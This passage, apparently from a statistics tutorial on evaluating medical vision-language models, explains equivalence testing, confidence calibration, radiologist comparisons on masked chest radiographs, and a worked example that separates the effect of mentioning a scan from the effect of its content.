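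Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results pass. The fourth would have been significant on its own but just misses its limit of 0.04.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. Equivalence testing checks whether the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. Liu and colleagues used a margin of 5 points to compare scans with blank pictures. The usual method is to run two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Lotfinia and colleagues set the margin at 10 points and compared each system with the text-only model on the questions that need the image.

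| System | Lead in balanced accuracy | 95% interval | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 16.5 | 14.3 to 18.6 | 14.7 to 18.4 | No |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.4 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.5 to 12.4 | Not established |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.7 | 5.3 to 10.0 | 5.6 to 9.6 | Yes |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 4.6 | 2.0 to 7.4 | 2.3 to 6.9 | Yes |

All four systems are significantly better than the text-only model, yet two of them are also equivalent to it. Both results can hold because the first means that the lead is above zero and the second that it is below 10 points. The interval for the lead is more informative than the label "equivalent", which depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, none of the four would qualify. A margin of 10 points is generous for a medical test, since a system with that lead would give the right answer for 10 more people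 in every 100 if half of them had the finding.

### Confidence is a poor substitute

In the masking test by Lotfinia and colleagues, all four image-using systems were less confident in the correct answers that changed when a mask hid the finding than in the correct answers that stayed the same. The gap was smallest for Gemma-4-26B (97.9% against 99.7%) and largest for the RAD-DINO classifier (68.7% against 91.2%). A hospital therefore could not use high confidence from these systems to pick out the answers that relied on the finding.

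LLaVA-Med-7B shows how misleading confidence can be. It answered yes whatever the picture, and its average confidence was 98% even when it was wrong.

A model's probabilities need the same reference levels as its answers. The text-only model saw no radiographs, but its probability of yes had an AUROC of 0.588 over all the questions. Some questions are more likely than others to have yes as the correct answer, so a model can rank them better than chance from the wording. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with a finding only to patients without that same finding, the text-only model's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5, and LLaVA-Med-7B's fell from 0.626 to 0.527.

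### Radiologists reading the same masked images

A model's masking result is easier to judge next to a human one, so Lotfinia and colleagues gave the same masked images to two radiologists, who had eight and ten years of experience. The radiologists read 200 radiographs, half of which showed the finding in the question. They also read the 100 radiographs with the finding again, once with the finding masked and once with a corner masked. The first radiologist also read them with the matched position masked. The radiologists read versions of the same radiograph in different sessions and did not see the correct answers or the models' answers.

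On the original radiographs, the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The best system, the RAD-DINO classifier, detected 95 of the 100 findings, more than either radiologist. But it also reported a finding in 49 of the 100 radiographs without one, compared with 14 and 26 for the radiologists. The comparison slightly favors the radiologists, who saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

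Hiding the finding changed 38.4% of the first radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the second's. The three vision-language models that used the image fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. In cases where the first radiologist judged that the box covered the finding's main location, the shares rose to 62.2% for the first radiologist and 24.4% for the second.

The design probably lowers the human figures. The readers were told to judge from the rest of the image if a rectangle covered the area they needed. Every masked radiograph also showed the finding, so a reader who noticed the pattern could answer yes whenever a rectangle appeared. Adding masked radiographs without the finding would remove this clue. The human range is also very uncertain because there were only two readers and their figures differ almost threefold.

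A second set of 80 radiographs had no sensible reference level because every image showed the finding. The study's three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% on it. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes, and MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without seeing an image.

This set also shows why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equivalent". The text-only model scored 7.5 points above the radiologists' majority answer, with a 95% interval from −5.9 to 21.1 and a 90% interval from −3.6 to 18.8. The 95% interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a difference. The 90% interval extends beyond 10 points, so the set has too few radiographs to establish equivalence either.

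### One table read line by line

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of 400 patients has a pneumothorax, and half of them do. Each question comes with a short patient record. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, and accuracy equals balanced accuracy if the model answers every question. When a scan is swapped, the correct answer is the one that fits the replacement.

| Input | Answered | Yes answers | Correct | Accuracy, answered questions | Accuracy, all questions |
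|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 400 | 80 | 240 | 60% | 60% |
| Scan announced, none supplied | 400 | 200 | 264 | 66% | 66% |
| Scan announced, unrelated picture | 320 | 150 | 208 | 65% | 52% |
| Scan announced, own scan | 400 | 196 | 304 | 76% | 76% |
| Same-label swap | 400 | 196 | 300 | 75% | 75% |
| Opposite-label swap | 400 | 196 | 196 | 49% | 49% |
| Own scan, finding masked (200 patients with a pneumothorax) | 200 | 108 | 108 | 54% | 54% |
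| Own scan, matched mask (the same 200) | 200 | 138 | 138 | 69% | 69% |
| Own scan, giveaway deleted from record | 400 | 190 | 296 | 74% | 74% |
| Own scan, neutral note added | 400 | 194 | 300 | 75% | 75% |
| Own scan, misleading note added | 400 | 200 | 220 | 55% | 55% |

With the record alone, the model scores 10 points higher than it would by giving the same answer to every case. Announcing a scan adds another 6 points (the mention effect) and raises the number of yes answers from 80 to 200. Correct yes answers rise from 60 to 132 and false alarms from 20 to 68. If no answers changed from yes to no, the model gained 72 correct answers and lost 48. In that case, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the confidence interval for the mention effect runs from 0.7 to 11.3 points. The rise in both correct yes answers and false alarms is what a lower decision threshold would produce,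 as in the depression experiment.

The model declines 80 questions when given the unrelated picture. If we score only the questions it answers, the presence effect is −1 point and the content effect is 11 points. If we count non-answers as wrong, the presence effect is −14 points and the content effect is 24, so more than half of the apparent content effect comes from refusals. The fairest comparison uses the 320 questions the model answers in both runs. If it scores 75% on these with the patient's own scan, the content effect is 10 points.

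The swaps test the content effect without showing the model an unusual image. A model that ignored the scan would give the same answers after a swap, and its two swap scores would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 124%, so the answers follow the diagnosis in the scan. The 24-point excess may understate the effect, because the record still supports the original diagnosis after an opposite-label swap.

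With the unmasked scan, the model found 150 of the 200 pneumothoraces, or 75%. Masking the finding lowered the score by 21 points and the matched mask lowered it by 6, so about 15 points of the drop came from hiding the marked region itself. Deleting the giveaway lowered the score by 2 points. If the model lost 20 cases and gained 12, the interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8, so the giveaway may have had no effect. The score was 20 points lower with the misleading note than with the neutral one, a difference almost twice as large as the gain from the scan's content.

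Simple subtraction is valid only if each effect is the same whatever else is in the prompt. The researcher can check this by running one more condition, with the patient's scan attached but not mentioned. Suppose the model scores 75% in this condition.

| | No scan supplied | Own scan supplied | Effect of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan not mentioned | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Scan mentioned | 66% | 76% | +10 |
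| Effect of the mention | +6 | +1 | |

Mentioning the scan is worth 6 points without a scan and 1 point with one. The total gain is 16 points, but whether 5 of them count toward the mention or the scan depends on which the researcher adds first. Splitting them equally would only be a convention. The 5-point interaction is also harder to measure than either effect because it depends on four runs instead of two, and with 400 questions its interval could easily include zero. The defensible claim about this model is therefore that supplying the scan adds 10 to 15 points and mentioning it adds 1 to 6.
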